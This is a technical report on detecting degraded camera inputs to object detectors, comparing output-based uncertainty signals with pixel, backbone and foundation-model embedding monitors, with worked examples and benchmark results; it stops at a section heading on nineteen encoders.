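# Detecting unreliable inputs to perception systems without signals from the detector

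## Unreliable inputs, silent failures and monitors

Object detection is the task of locating things of interest in an image and marking each with a box and a class, such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Self-driving cars, drones and surveillance systems use neural networks called detectors for this task. Developers train and validate a detector under a certain range of imaging conditions, called its nominal conditions. For most detectors, this means clear, well-exposed images. On the road, fog, low sun, dirt on the lens, motion blur and heavy video compression can degrade the images. The detector still produces output for them, and that output can look ordinary. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that fail silently in this way, with predictions that stay confident after the visual evidence has deteriorated.

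A silent failure is an error that nothing in the system's output reveals. A missed pedestrian is the clearest example, because the detector outputs no box for a missed object and so no confidence score that could signal the error. Engineers can add a monitor, which scores each input and raises an alarm when the perception system should not be trusted. The monitor can compute this score from the detector's output or from a representation of the image, and the difference matters most when the detector returns nothing.

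### From pixels to reported objects

The first part of the detector's network, the backbone, turns the image's grid of pixel values into features, arrays of numbers that encode edges and textures in the early layers and larger shapes in the later ones. Further layers use these features to propose many candidate boxes and give each one a score for every class. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports about 8,400 candidates per image for YOLO-World and about 900 for Grounding DINO, two detectors that take class names as text. Most candidates cover background or duplicate one another. A final step discards every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold, and many detectors also remove duplicates. The detector reports the remaining candidates as objects.

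People choose the threshold separately for each network. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark of person detection in aerial search and rescue, sets it at 0.99 for the detector Faster R-CNN, 0.65 for RT-DETR and 0.45 for YOLOv11. A candidate with a score of 0.7 therefore counts as a person if it comes from RT-DETR but is discarded if it comes from Faster R-CNN.

A detector misses an object when all the object's candidate boxes score below the threshold. Belal and colleagues show an image in which a cluster of 167 candidate boxes covers a real person, but the highest score is only 0.14, so the detector reports no one. The same image contains 45 candidates for a dog that isn't there, with a top score of 0.15, so any threshold low enough to include the person would also include the dog.

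The usual measure of a detector's accuracy, mean average precision (mAP), accounts for both false detections and missed objects. For one class of object, average precision summarises how precision (the share of returned boxes that are correct) changes as the confidence threshold falls and recall (the share of real objects found) rises. mAP averages these scores over all classes, usually on a scale to 100. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps a hand-drawn box by at least a stated amount. Since mAP covers the whole range of thresholds, measuring how many pedestrians a car misses at the one threshold its makers chose requires the recall at that threshold instead.

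### Three frames

Suppose that the same forward-facing camera records three frames on the same stretch of road.

| Frame | On the road | Visibility | Detector returns | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nobody | clear | nothing | yes |
| B | one pedestrian | clear | one pedestrian | yes |
| C | the same pedestrian | dense fog | nothing | no |

The output is the same empty list for A and C, so software that plans the car's path from that list has no more reason to brake in C than in A. Becker and colleagues note more generally that an absence of detections does not imply reliable perception, because severe degradation often leaves few or no detections, together with high confidence that no objects are there.

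Frame C is invented, but experiments produce milder versions of it. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), a drone detector trained only on clean images lost recall sharply as the fog thickened, meaning it missed many more objects, but its precision did not follow the same pattern. In one pair of images in *AegisBench*, RT-DETR finds 16 of the 18 people in a clean aerial frame, but only 7 after the experimenters add a dust haze. The seven remaining boxes are still on people, so someone who inspected only those boxes would find nothing wrong and would not learn of the eleven people the detector missed.

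Fog can harm detection less than it does in Frame C. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) took detectors trained on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in real bad weather. Pedestrian detection scored between 0.46 and 0.58 in fog and snow, but only between 0.31 and 0.42 in rain and at night. Frame C therefore represents only fog thick enough to make this particular detector fail.

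### Degradation, covariate shift and semantic shift

Image degradation is a loss of image fidelity through blur, noise, compression, weather, glare, dirt or low resolution. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts degradations by the stage at which they arise: the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing and compression, or data transfer. This matters because degradations that look similar can have different causes. Defocus depends on aperture and distance, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure. A detector that handles artificial blur may still fail on both.

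Degradation is usually a covariate shift, a change in how images look while the kinds of object in them stay the same. If an operation h turns a clean image x into a degraded image h(x), the distribution of h(x) differs from that of x, but the correct label y does not change. The step from frame B to frame C is such a shift because the pedestrian is in the same place and only the air is different.

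A semantic shift is a change in what images contain. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog that crosses the road in front of a system whose training classes include no dogs. The system has no correct class for the dog, even if the image is flawless. The paper calls the dog a "novelty", though, and reserves "semantic shift" for familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes or in unfamiliar situations, such as pedestrians in winter clothes for a detector trained in summer.

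Their winter example also leads to a mixed case. Heavy snowfall lowers contrast and covers the image with flakes, which is a covariate shift, but it also changes the content by putting snowploughs and people in thick coats on the road. Natural weather nearly always mixes the two to some degree. This complicates experiments, because a score that separates snowy images from clear ones may be responding to the changed content.

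Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if either kind of shift makes it unlike the training data. But as Ferreira and colleagues point out, some OOD inputs are harmless, and some inputs that resemble the training data still lead to errors.

### How much detectors lose

Real driving data rarely includes a pair like B and C, which show the same moment with and without fog, so researchers create such pairs artificially. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the method for image classification in 2019 with the ImageNet-C test suite, and Michaelis and colleagues applied it to object detection the same year. The experimenter takes an ordinary test set, applies one artificial corruption to each image at one of five severity levels, leaves the annotations unchanged and runs the detector again. Any fall in mAP then comes from the corruption's effect on the detector, except with a few corruptions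 that warp the image and so move objects away from their annotated boxes.

The standard list has fifteen entries: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes of brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Applying each one at all five levels produces 75 versions of every image. The version for detectors is most often based on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and is called COCO-C.

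Losses under these suites remain large. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the averages below. The last column, added here, gives the relative loss.

| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on COCO-C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 53% |
| RetinaNet | 36.3 | 17.1 | 53% |
| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 45% |

Yang and colleagues also propose a robustness training method, which raises YOLOv8s on COCO-C from 25.5 to 27.0 but leaves most of the gap open. All four detectors date from 2023 or earlier, but later designs have the same problem. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on a mixture of corruptions, and the mAP of each fell steadily as severity rose. A wider comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 61 detectors and takes each one's worst result over all corruptions at a given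 severity. Accuracy on clean images has risen over the years, but this worst-case accuracy has not kept up.

An obvious remedy is to train the detector on bad images. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with three densities of fog, tests this directly. A detector trained on clean images lost between 19% and 61% of its clean mAP in the fog. Removing haze with software before detection recovered a third to a half of the loss at best, while separate detectors trained on each density of fog recovered essentially all of it. Training therefore works very well for conditions that the developers foresaw and could simulate. It offers much less assurance about problems nobody thought to include, such as a cracked lens or a failing sensor, and a monitor is useful mainly for detecting these.

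The same severity level can mean different amounts of change in different corruptions, because the programmer of each corruption sets its levels. Becker and colleagues compared the levels using, among other measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a degraded image with its original pixel by pixel. It is given in decibels, and a lower value means a stronger change. JPEG compression at level 5, the harshest, has a PSNR of 24.4 decibels, while fog at level 1, the mildest, has 13.9. Two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" also differ: at level 1, one gives 27.5 decibels and the other leaves the image almost unchanged. Elastic distortion even becomes weaker between levels 2 and 3. Becker and colleagues stress that PSNR does not measure how hard an image is for a detector, so it cannot simply replace the levels. A result such as "95% of severity-3 images caught" may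 therefore represent quite different performance in two experiments.

Artificial corruptions may also differ from real ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* presents evidence that they can serve as a proxy for real shifts in conditions, but it used real-weather images only for semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel, and tested detectors on synthetic images alone.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

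In safety engineering, a monitor checks whether a system is violating a safety property and, if so, triggers a corrective action. Ferreira and colleagues argue that perception needs its own monitors because conventional ones tend to assume that perception's output is correct. In this report, a monitor consists of a score S(x), computed for each image x, and a threshold τ. The monitor warns if S(x) > τ and otherwise accepts the image.

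This threshold is separate from the detector's confidence threshold, and engineers can set it without any examples of failure. Becker and colleagues score clean validation images, choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set τ to match. At a rate of 5%, τ is the value exceeded by the scores of 5% of clean images. It then stays fixed, although a new camera may require recalibration.

Comparing two monitors requires a measure that does not depend on the choice of τ. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. For example, three clean images with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and three degraded images with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 form nine pairs of one clean and one degraded image. The degraded image has the higher score in every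 pair except the one with scores of 0.4 and 0.3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A monitor that assigned scores at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept, so it doesn't show how the monitor performs at any particular threshold τ. In the toy case, a monitor with τ at 0.25 catches all three degraded images but raises a false alarm on the clean image at 0.4. Raising τ to 0.45 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the degraded image at 0.3.

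A companion metric, FPR95, measures error at a single threshold. It is the error rate on one class of input when the threshold accepts 95% of the other, for instance the share of clean images that set off an alarm when τ is low enough to catch 95% of the degraded ones. Authors differ on which class is which, so each has to specify their choice.

### The question

Becker and colleagues express the role of a monitor as a product:

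P_deg(y | x, D) = P(y | x, D) · P_deg(x)

Here x is the image, y the detector's output and D the training data. The detector's factor, P(y | x, D), is the probability of the output given the image. The factor P_deg(x) describes whether the image lies within an acceptable visual range, independent of y. In frames A and C the output is the same empty list, and the detector may assign it the same confidence. If so, only P_deg(x) can separate the two frames, and it has to be high for A and low for C. The question is whether a system can estimate P_deg(x) well enough to do this without the detector's boxes and scores.

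## Detector-dependent and representation-level signals

Whether a monitor that estimates P_deg(x) can separate frame A from frame C depends on what it measures. A detector-dependent signal is a warning score computed from the detector's output (its boxes, classes and confidences) or from the uncertainty of that output. A representation-level signal comes from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents a whole image. The detector gives identical outputs for frames A and C, but the frames' embeddings can differ because fog changes the pixels even where the detector finds nothing.

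### Where a signal comes from and what it is fitted to

A monitor can take measurements from the raw pixels, a separate image encoder, the detector's backbone or the detector's output. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues groups monitors similarly, but it also includes extra sensors as a source and puts networks that estimate their own uncertainty in a separate class.

Monitors also differ in the data needed to develop them. Some require only clean images, which every developer has. Others learn from deliberately degraded images. Failure predictors learn from records of where a particular detector was right or wrong, so developers must run that detector on labelled images.

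| Signal read from | Fitted to clean images only | Fitted to degraded images | Fitted to the detector's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | grey-level entropy, frequency statistics, auto-encoders | BRISQUE | failure predictors on camera images |
| Separate encoder | distance from clean images in a general-purpose embedding | ARNIQA | failure predictors on embeddings |
| Detector's backbone | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, normalizing flows | degradation manifold, clean-or-degraded classifier | failure predictors on hidden layers |
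| Detector's output | confidence, class entropy, box variance, dropout, ensembles | – | rules for discarding doubtful boxes, PCR |

Grey-level entropy measures how evenly an image uses the available shades of grey, and frequency statistics measure how much fine detail it contains. An auto-encoder compresses and rebuilds an image, and a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar input. BRISQUE is an older quality score based on human ratings of degraded pictures, while ARNIQA is a newer network that learns to group images by their degradation. The distance and density methods in the backbone row compare an image's features with those of clean images. The output signals are in the first column because they need no training data beyond the detector's own. The dash marks a combination that no work discussed here uses.

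Some methods don't fit neatly into one row. GradNorm, which has a strong result on fog and rain, is one example. It computes its score from gradients backpropagated from a network's output through its weights.

Everything above the last row works without boxes, but is independent of the detector only to varying degrees. A pixel statistic shares only the camera with the detector. A separate encoder has its own weights, though it may have learned from similar photographs. A monitor on backbone features uses the detector's weights, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have to retrain their monitoring branch if the architecture or the layers they read change. The detector itself can stay as it is.

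Ferreira and colleagues call a monitor's independence from the detector "a double-edged sword", because a monitor with no access to the detector can't easily anticipate which inputs that detector will get wrong. They consider input monitoring effective where engineers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the detector is reliable within them. In other cases, they prefer monitors fitted to the specific network.

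### How a detector's output becomes a warning score

The simplest output signal is the uncertainty u = 1 − s, where s is the confidence score that the detector already gives each box. A box with a score of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1.

Class entropy uses the scores of all the classes together. If p_k is the probability of class k, then the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

and it is largest when the probability is spread evenly. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. A box that might equally well be a pedestrian or a cyclist therefore has a high entropy. Ferreira and colleagues caution that the usual formula for these probabilities, the softmax, merely normalises the network's raw scores and often gives overconfident results.

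Neither signal describes the position of the box. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that ordinary detectors predict box coordinates without any estimate of their uncertainty. A variance network supplies one. For each box it predicts a normal distribution over the four coordinates, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how far each coordinate may be off and how their errors go together. Three formulas reduce Σ to one number:

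- The trace adds up the four variances.
- The determinant measures the volume of the region in which the box plausibly lies. If the coordinates vary independently, it is the product of the variances.
- The entropy of the distribution is ½ ln((2πe)⁴ det Σ).

For independent coordinates with variances of 4, 4, 9 and 9 square pixels, the trace is 26 and the determinant is 1,296.

Becker and colleagues compared three ways to train a variance network. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) rewards a high predicted probability density at the true box. The energy score (ES) compares samples from the predicted distribution with the true box. Direct moment matching (DMM) fits the predicted variance to the squared error. In their experiments, NLL often gave diffuse uncertainties, DMM tended towards overconfidence, and ES was more balanced.

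*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) argues for measuring class and box uncertainty separately, since either classification or localization can fail without the other. It then sets uncertainty thresholds based on the costs of different mistakes and discards boxes that exceed them. This filtering can remove a false pedestrian detection but can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

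Other methods compare several outputs for the same scene. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, runs the detector several times on one image and measures how much the boxes and scores vary. An ensemble instead compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. Both multiply the computing time, which matters on a vehicle that has to process each frame before the next one arrives.

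A system can also run detectors of different designs and treat disagreement as the warning. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much such detectors' errors overlap. They recorded images in the driving simulator CARLA, ran seven detectors on them and compared all 21 pairs. They counted both real objects and false detections as items, and for each pair they calculated the average share of items in an image that both detectors get wrong and the average share that at least one gets wrong. The difference is the share that exactly one detector gets wrong, and only those items produce a disagreement.

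| Pair | Wrong in at least one | Wrong in both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| FCOS and SSD | 32% | 7% | 25% |

The last column is the difference between the published values, calculated before rounding. More than 60% of the items with an error produce no disagreement between the two YOLO models, compared with about 22% for FCOS and SSD. FCOS and SSD, the more varied pair, therefore reveal more of their errors, but they also disagree almost three times as often.

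Nagao and Machida attribute the difference to architecture, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the pair with the most overlap, SSD and YOLOv5n, have quite different designs. SSD was also the least accurate of the five detectors they scored individually, and weak detectors may miss the same difficult objects.

Box-level signals still have to become one score per image. A common solution is top-k averaging, which takes the mean uncertainty of the k most confident boxes:

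S_k(x) = (u₁ + … + u_k) / k

Limiting the average to a few confident boxes prevents a crowd of doubtful candidates from dominating it.

### A top-3 score for the three frames

Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian in frame B a confidence of 0.9. Frame B then has one box, with an uncertainty of 0.1, while frames A and C have none. The formula for S₃ needs three boxes, so the programmer has to decide how to handle the missing ones.

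| Treatment of missing boxes | Frame A (empty, clear) | Frame B (pedestrian, clear) | Frame C (pedestrian, fog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only the boxes that exist | undefined | 0.10 | undefined |
| Count each missing box as u = 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Count each missing box as u = 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A and C get the same result under every rule. If missing boxes count as fully uncertain, a threshold low enough to flag C also flags every empty road. If they count as certain, C looks safer than B, the frame in which the detector found the pedestrian.

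Repeated runs don't help if they all return nothing. If ten dropout passes over frame C all produce empty lists, the outputs don't vary, just as with frame A.

### The missing-candidates argument

Becker and colleagues use this problem as a general argument against output signals. It has three premises:

1. Output signals need object candidates from which to compute a score.
2. Strong degradation removes those candidates.
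3. An empty output is also the correct output for an empty scene.

If all three hold, the detector gives the same output for a clear, empty road as for a foggy one with a missed pedestrian, so no function of that output can distinguish them.

How much this costs depends on how often the output is empty. Let p be the share of clean frames for which the detector returns nothing, and q the share of degraded frames. A proportion pq of all clean–degraded pairs then consists of two empty outputs. These pairs tie, and AUROC counts a tie as one half, so even a signal that ordered every other pair correctly could reach at most

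AUROC = 1 − pq/2

The limit is 0.997 on a busy street with p = 0.02 and q = 0.3, where it hardly matters, but it drops to 0.64 on a quiet country road with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The argument is therefore strongest where a missed pedestrian would be the only object in view.

The third premise holds for a single frame, but a system with memory can also use earlier frames. If frame B came just before frame C, the pedestrian's sudden disappearance would be suspicious. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that flag objects that appear and disappear across successive frames, and another that compares the detections from two cameras to find missed objects. None of these monitors would react to a pedestrian whom the fog had hidden from both cameras since the start.

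The evidence for the second premise shows a gradual loss of boxes. In the dusty *AegisBench* frame, some boxes remained, and their confidences may have fallen enough to raise a warning. The argument applies in full only when no boxes are left.

The first premise is the most open to challenge. Even when a network outputs no detections, it has scored candidates before discarding them, and a monitor could use those scores. *BayesOD* (2019) moved in this direction by statistically combining all the candidates for an object instead of removing duplicate boxes, as is usual. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) proposed, as future work, estimating uncertainty at every candidate location to obtain a probability of missed objects.

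Suppose that the best three discarded candidates score 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 in frame A, and 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 in frame C, where a faint outline of the pedestrian remains. These scores distinguish the two frames, but the top-3 uncertainty is higher for the safe frame A (0.96) than for the dangerous frame C (0.88). A monitor that uses these scores would have to treat a middling score as more alarming than a very low one.

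Even then it would face the problem in Belal and colleagues' example, where a phantom dog scored slightly higher than a real person. An empty road with a phantom dog would set off the same alarm as a road with a hidden person. As the fog thickens, the pedestrian's scores may also fall to the level of the background, and the discarded candidates in A and C would then look alike.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tested whether a detector's location scores can support a claim that an area is empty. They drew 50 random rectangles on each street scene from the Cityscapes dataset and compared the predicted probability that each rectangle was empty with the truth. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, Faster R-CNN and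 CenterNet had an error of 0.9915, close to the worst possible value of 1.

The cause is probably how the location scores are combined into a probability for an area. The calculation treats locations as independent and multiplies their probabilities of being empty, so many slightly uncertain locations can bring the product close to zero. Riedlinger and colleagues observed this effect directly in segmentation networks, where confidence that an area was free vanished if any single pixel was uncertain.

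Their own detector avoids the multiplication. It predicts an intensity λ at each point of the image, which describes how densely object centres are expected there, and calculates the probability that a region R contains none as

P(R is empty) = exp(−∫_R λ)

One version has an error of 0.0029 for a rectangle of the same size. The error rises to 0.084 if the rectangle must also not overlap any object's box. All three versions have lower ordinary accuracy than Faster R-CNN, with an mAP between 49 and 55 compared with 59.

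These results weaken the first premise without overturning it. A detector can attach a meaningful probability to an empty area if it is trained to do so. But a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. One that gave every rectangle the average frequency of emptiness would be perfectly calibrated and useless as a monitor. Likewise, Faster R-CNN's very poor calibration doesn't prove that its discarded scores rank images badly. Riedlinger and colleagues also didn't use a fog or corruption benchmark. Their network estimates λ from the image, so in frame C it could predict a low intensity where the fog hides the pedestrian.

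### What output signals achieve on corrupted images

Becker and colleagues trained or obtained nine probabilistic detectors, one for each combination of three architectures and three training objectives. They used top-3 scores to separate clean COCO images from copies with mixed corruptions. The table gives the AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, for some of the signals.

| Signal and detector | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
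|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, RetinaNet (NLL) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Class entropy, Faster R-CNN (ES) | 54.7 | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| Class entropy, RetinaNet (ES) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Box entropy, RetinaNet (ES) | 52.7 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| Box trace, RetinaNet (ES) | 52.6 | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| Box determinant, DETR (ES) | 45.8 | 34.0 | 31.5 |

At severity 1 the signals are little better than chance. Confidence improves steadily as severity increases, but at a practical threshold, with false alarms on 5% of clean images, the RetinaNet confidence score misses 90% of the degraded images at severity 1 and still misses 53% at severity 5. BRISQUE, which uses only pixels, reaches an AUROC of 74.7 at severity 1 and 82.5 at severity 5.

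Box variance is even weaker. None of the 27 combinations of detector and variance formula reaches 67 at any severity. The determinant from one DETR model falls far below 50, which means the model usually assigned *smaller* box uncertainties to the degraded images. Reversing the score would give 68.5, but a developer with only clean images could not know to reverse it.

Entropy is an increasing function of the determinant, so the two should rank single boxes identically. But for RetinaNet trained with ES, the determinant reaches only 56.4 at severity 5, ten points below the entropy. The gap presumably comes from averaging over the top three boxes. One very large determinant can outweigh the other two, while the logarithm in the entropy limits its influence.

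The upward trend in confidence doesn't fit the simplest form of the missing-candidates argument. If degradation destroyed the signal by removing boxes, confidence should do worst at severity 5, where it does best. The test images may explain this. Almost every COCO photograph contains a labelled object, so an empty or unconvincing output is a good sign that something has gone wrong. A test with many empty roads would remove that clue. The COCO results therefore show that output signals are weak, but provide little evidence about the empty-scene problem, which could make them even weaker.

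The design also puts output signals at a disadvantage because it treats every corrupted image as one that should trigger an alarm, including mildly corrupted images on which the detector still works well. A confidence score that raises no alarm on such an image counts as a miss, although an operator might prefer no alarm there.

Output signals do much better on a related task. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's mAP on a new set of images without labels. Their method, PCR, examines the candidates that exist before non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, and calculates two scores:

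- **Consistency** compares each final box with the smallest rectangle that encloses all the candidates overlapping it, and gives most weight to boxes with low confidence. A high value means that the detector repeatedly settled on a region without being sure of an object there, which goes with a lower mAP.
- **Reliability** measures how far high-confidence candidates support the high-confidence final boxes. A high value goes with a higher mAP.

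Yoo and colleagues average both scores over a whole dataset and fit a linear formula that estimates mAP from the averages. They create training data for the formula by applying the ImageNet-C corruptions to several labelled datasets at varying severity, then test it on a held-out dataset. With RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, the estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods, including one that uses dropout to check how stable the boxes are.

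This success is compatible with the weak results for single images because averaging removes much of the variation between scenes. A rough model treats images as independent and scores as normally distributed, with equal spread on clean and degraded images. In this model, the single-image AUROC of 0.529 for confidence at severity 1 rises to about 0.77 for averages over 100 images and 0.99 over 1,000. A fleet operator could use such a signal to detect that yesterday's recordings were poor. But a car that meets a fog bank needs a warning within a few frames, and those frames show nearly the same scene, so averaging them removes little of the variation between scenes.

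PCR also has the empty-output problem. Its consistency score divides by the number of final boxes, and its reliability score divides by a sum over the candidates around them, so both are undefined when there are no final boxes. A very low confidence threshold makes this rare, but the scores then depend on weak candidates, whose limits were shown in the phantom dog example.

### An empty scene, a swapped detector and a shared blind spot

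Three questions help to compare the families. Can a monitor distinguish a clear, empty scene from a degraded one in which the detector finds nothing? What happens to the monitor when engineers replace the detector? What conditions could make the detector and the monitor fail together? The entries below follow mainly from how each family works, and some also have experimental evidence.

| Family | Empty scene | Swapped detector | Shared blind spot |
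|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | possible | monitor still works | limits of the camera |
| Separate encoder | possible | monitor still works | similar training data |
| Backbone features | possible | may need retraining | details that the backbone discards |
| Confidence, entropy, box variance | not from an empty output | scores change | any failure that leaves the output looking normal |
| Dropout and ensembles | not if every run is empty | needs new runs or members | errors common to all runs |
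| Several detectors | only if one still finds the object | disagreement rate changes | errors common to all detectors |

"Possible" in the first column does not mean guaranteed. A clean picture of bare tarmac under a grey sky contains little fine detail, so a frequency statistic may misclassify it as blurred. A representation-level monitor can distinguish a foggy scene from an empty one only if its embedding responds more strongly to the fog than to the emptiness.

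The swap test shows that the performance of an output signal can depend heavily on the detector, which isn't apparent from the best results alone. Class entropy reaches 77.6 at severity 5 with Faster R-CNN, but only 51.9 with RetinaNet under the same training objective. One possible reason is that RetinaNet scores each class separately instead of dividing one total probability among all of them, so its scores don't form the probability distribution that the entropy formula requires. Confidence varies less between detectors, with values at severity 5 ranging from 70.1 for one DETR model to 77.7 for the best RetinaNet. An engineer who replaced Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet but kept a monitor based on class entropy could lose nearly all of its ability to detect unreliable inputs, without seeing any error message.

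Pixel statistics and separate encoders produce the same scores after the detector is replaced, but their thresholds may no longer suit the system. If the new detector performs better in fog, the old threshold causes needless alarms, and if it performs worse, the monitor warns too late. Replacing the detector is a larger problem for failure predictors, because they were trained on the old detector's errors.

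Errors shared by all detectors are the hardest to rule out, though adding detectors reduces them. When Nagao and Machida increased the number of different models from one to five, the average share of items that every model got wrong fell from 19% to 4%. Running one detector on five neighbouring cameras instead lowered it only to 10%. These figures cover a whole simulated drive, so the share could be considerably larger in dense fog, which affects every camera and model at once.

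Backbone features have a subtler version of the problem, because training a detector to recognise a pedestrian despite small changes in image quality can remove the information that a monitor needs. Becker and colleagues measured how well YOLOv10 features separate clean from degraded images without further training. The last backbone layer alone gave an AUROC of 64.8 at severity 5, while a combination of six layers, including early ones, gave 80.4. The detector therefore still contains much of the evidence of degradation, but a monitor that uses only the deepest layer will miss a good part of it.

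## Distance and density in general-purpose image embeddings

A vision foundation model is a large image encoder trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. An engineer can build a monitor on such an encoder without retraining it or having access to the detector. The monitor records how the detector's training images are distributed in the embedding space, and warns when a new image lies far from them or in a region that contains few of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, says that foundation models can detect covariate shift "zero-shot", meaning without any examples of the shift.

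*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on street scenes with 19 encoders. The best combination of encoder and density model caught every image with dense synthetic fog, but performance depended heavily on both choices and on the kind of bad weather.

### From reference images to a warning score

The method has four steps:

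1. Run the encoder F on every image in the detector's training set. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. Each image xᵢ becomes an embedding fᵢ = F(xᵢ), usually a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers.
2. Fit a model of how these reference embeddings are distributed.
3. Encode each new image x in the same way and compute how poorly its embedding f fits the model. The result is the warning score S(x).
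4. Warn if S(x) > τ.

The simplest model is a single point, the mean f̄ of the reference embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how closely a new embedding points in the same direction:

cos(f, f̄) = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Here f · f̄ is the dot product and ‖f‖ is the length of f. The cosine similarity is 1 when f and f̄ point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since a high similarity means a normal image, the warning score is S = 1 − cos(f, f̄).

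Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image, and the three training images have embeddings (5, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their mean is (4, 3), which has length 5. The three frames from the start might score as follows.

| Frame | Embedding | Dot product with mean | Length | Cosine | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty, clear) | (5, 3) | 29 | 5.83 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| B (pedestrian, clear) | (3, 3) | 21 | 4.24 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
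| C (pedestrian, fog) | (1, 4) | 16 | 4.12 | 0.776 | 0.224 |

The training images score at most 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 accepts all of them, as well as A and B, and flags C. The example assumes that fog turns the embedding in a new direction, but whether it does depends on the encoder.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so an embedding of (40, 30) would score as perfectly normal. A single mean also describes varied data badly. If half the training images show open roads near (1, 0) and half show tunnels near (0, 1), the mean points halfway between them. A strange image at (1, 1) then gets S = 0, while every ordinary image gets about 0.29.

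Keser and colleagues also tried averaging an image's cosine similarity to every training image. If all the embeddings have unit length, this average is a constant multiple of the image's similarity to the mean training embedding, so both scores rank images identically. In the weather tests, the two scores gave almost the same results, and the similarity to the mean takes far less computation.

A Gaussian mixture handles several clusters. It describes the reference embeddings as a sum of K bell-shaped clouds:

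p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ), with S = −log p(f)

Each cloud has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ that sets its shape. If the open roads and the tunnels each spread by 0.1 around their centres, the log density at (1, 1) is about 49 lower than at either centre, so the mixture easily flags the strange image.

In 768 dimensions, a single Gaussian in the mixture has 296,064 parameters, far more than the number of training images. Keser and colleagues choose K with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit but subtracts a penalty for each parameter. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits a mixture to the features of a driving network. It compresses the features to 128 dimensions and gives each Gaussian a diagonal covariance matrix, so 64 Gaussians need only about 16,400 parameters in total.

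A normalizing flow doesn't assume clouds of any particular shape. It is a neural network g that maps embeddings to a standard normal distribution and that can also be run backwards. The density of an embedding is

p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) · |det J_g(f)|

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. Its determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space around f. In one dimension, suppose that the reference values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The flow g(f) = (f − 10)/2 maps a value of 14 to 2, where the standard normal density is 0.054. The derivative of g is ½, so p(14) = 0.027.

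For real embeddings, Keser and colleagues use a design called Real-NVP. Each layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ alone and computes

y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where s and t are small neural networks and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Because x₁ passes through unchanged, s and t can be recomputed from it and the step undone. The logarithm of the determinant is simply the sum of the values of s(x₁). Shuffling the coordinates between layers lets every coordinate change eventually.

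### Nineteen encoders on street scenes

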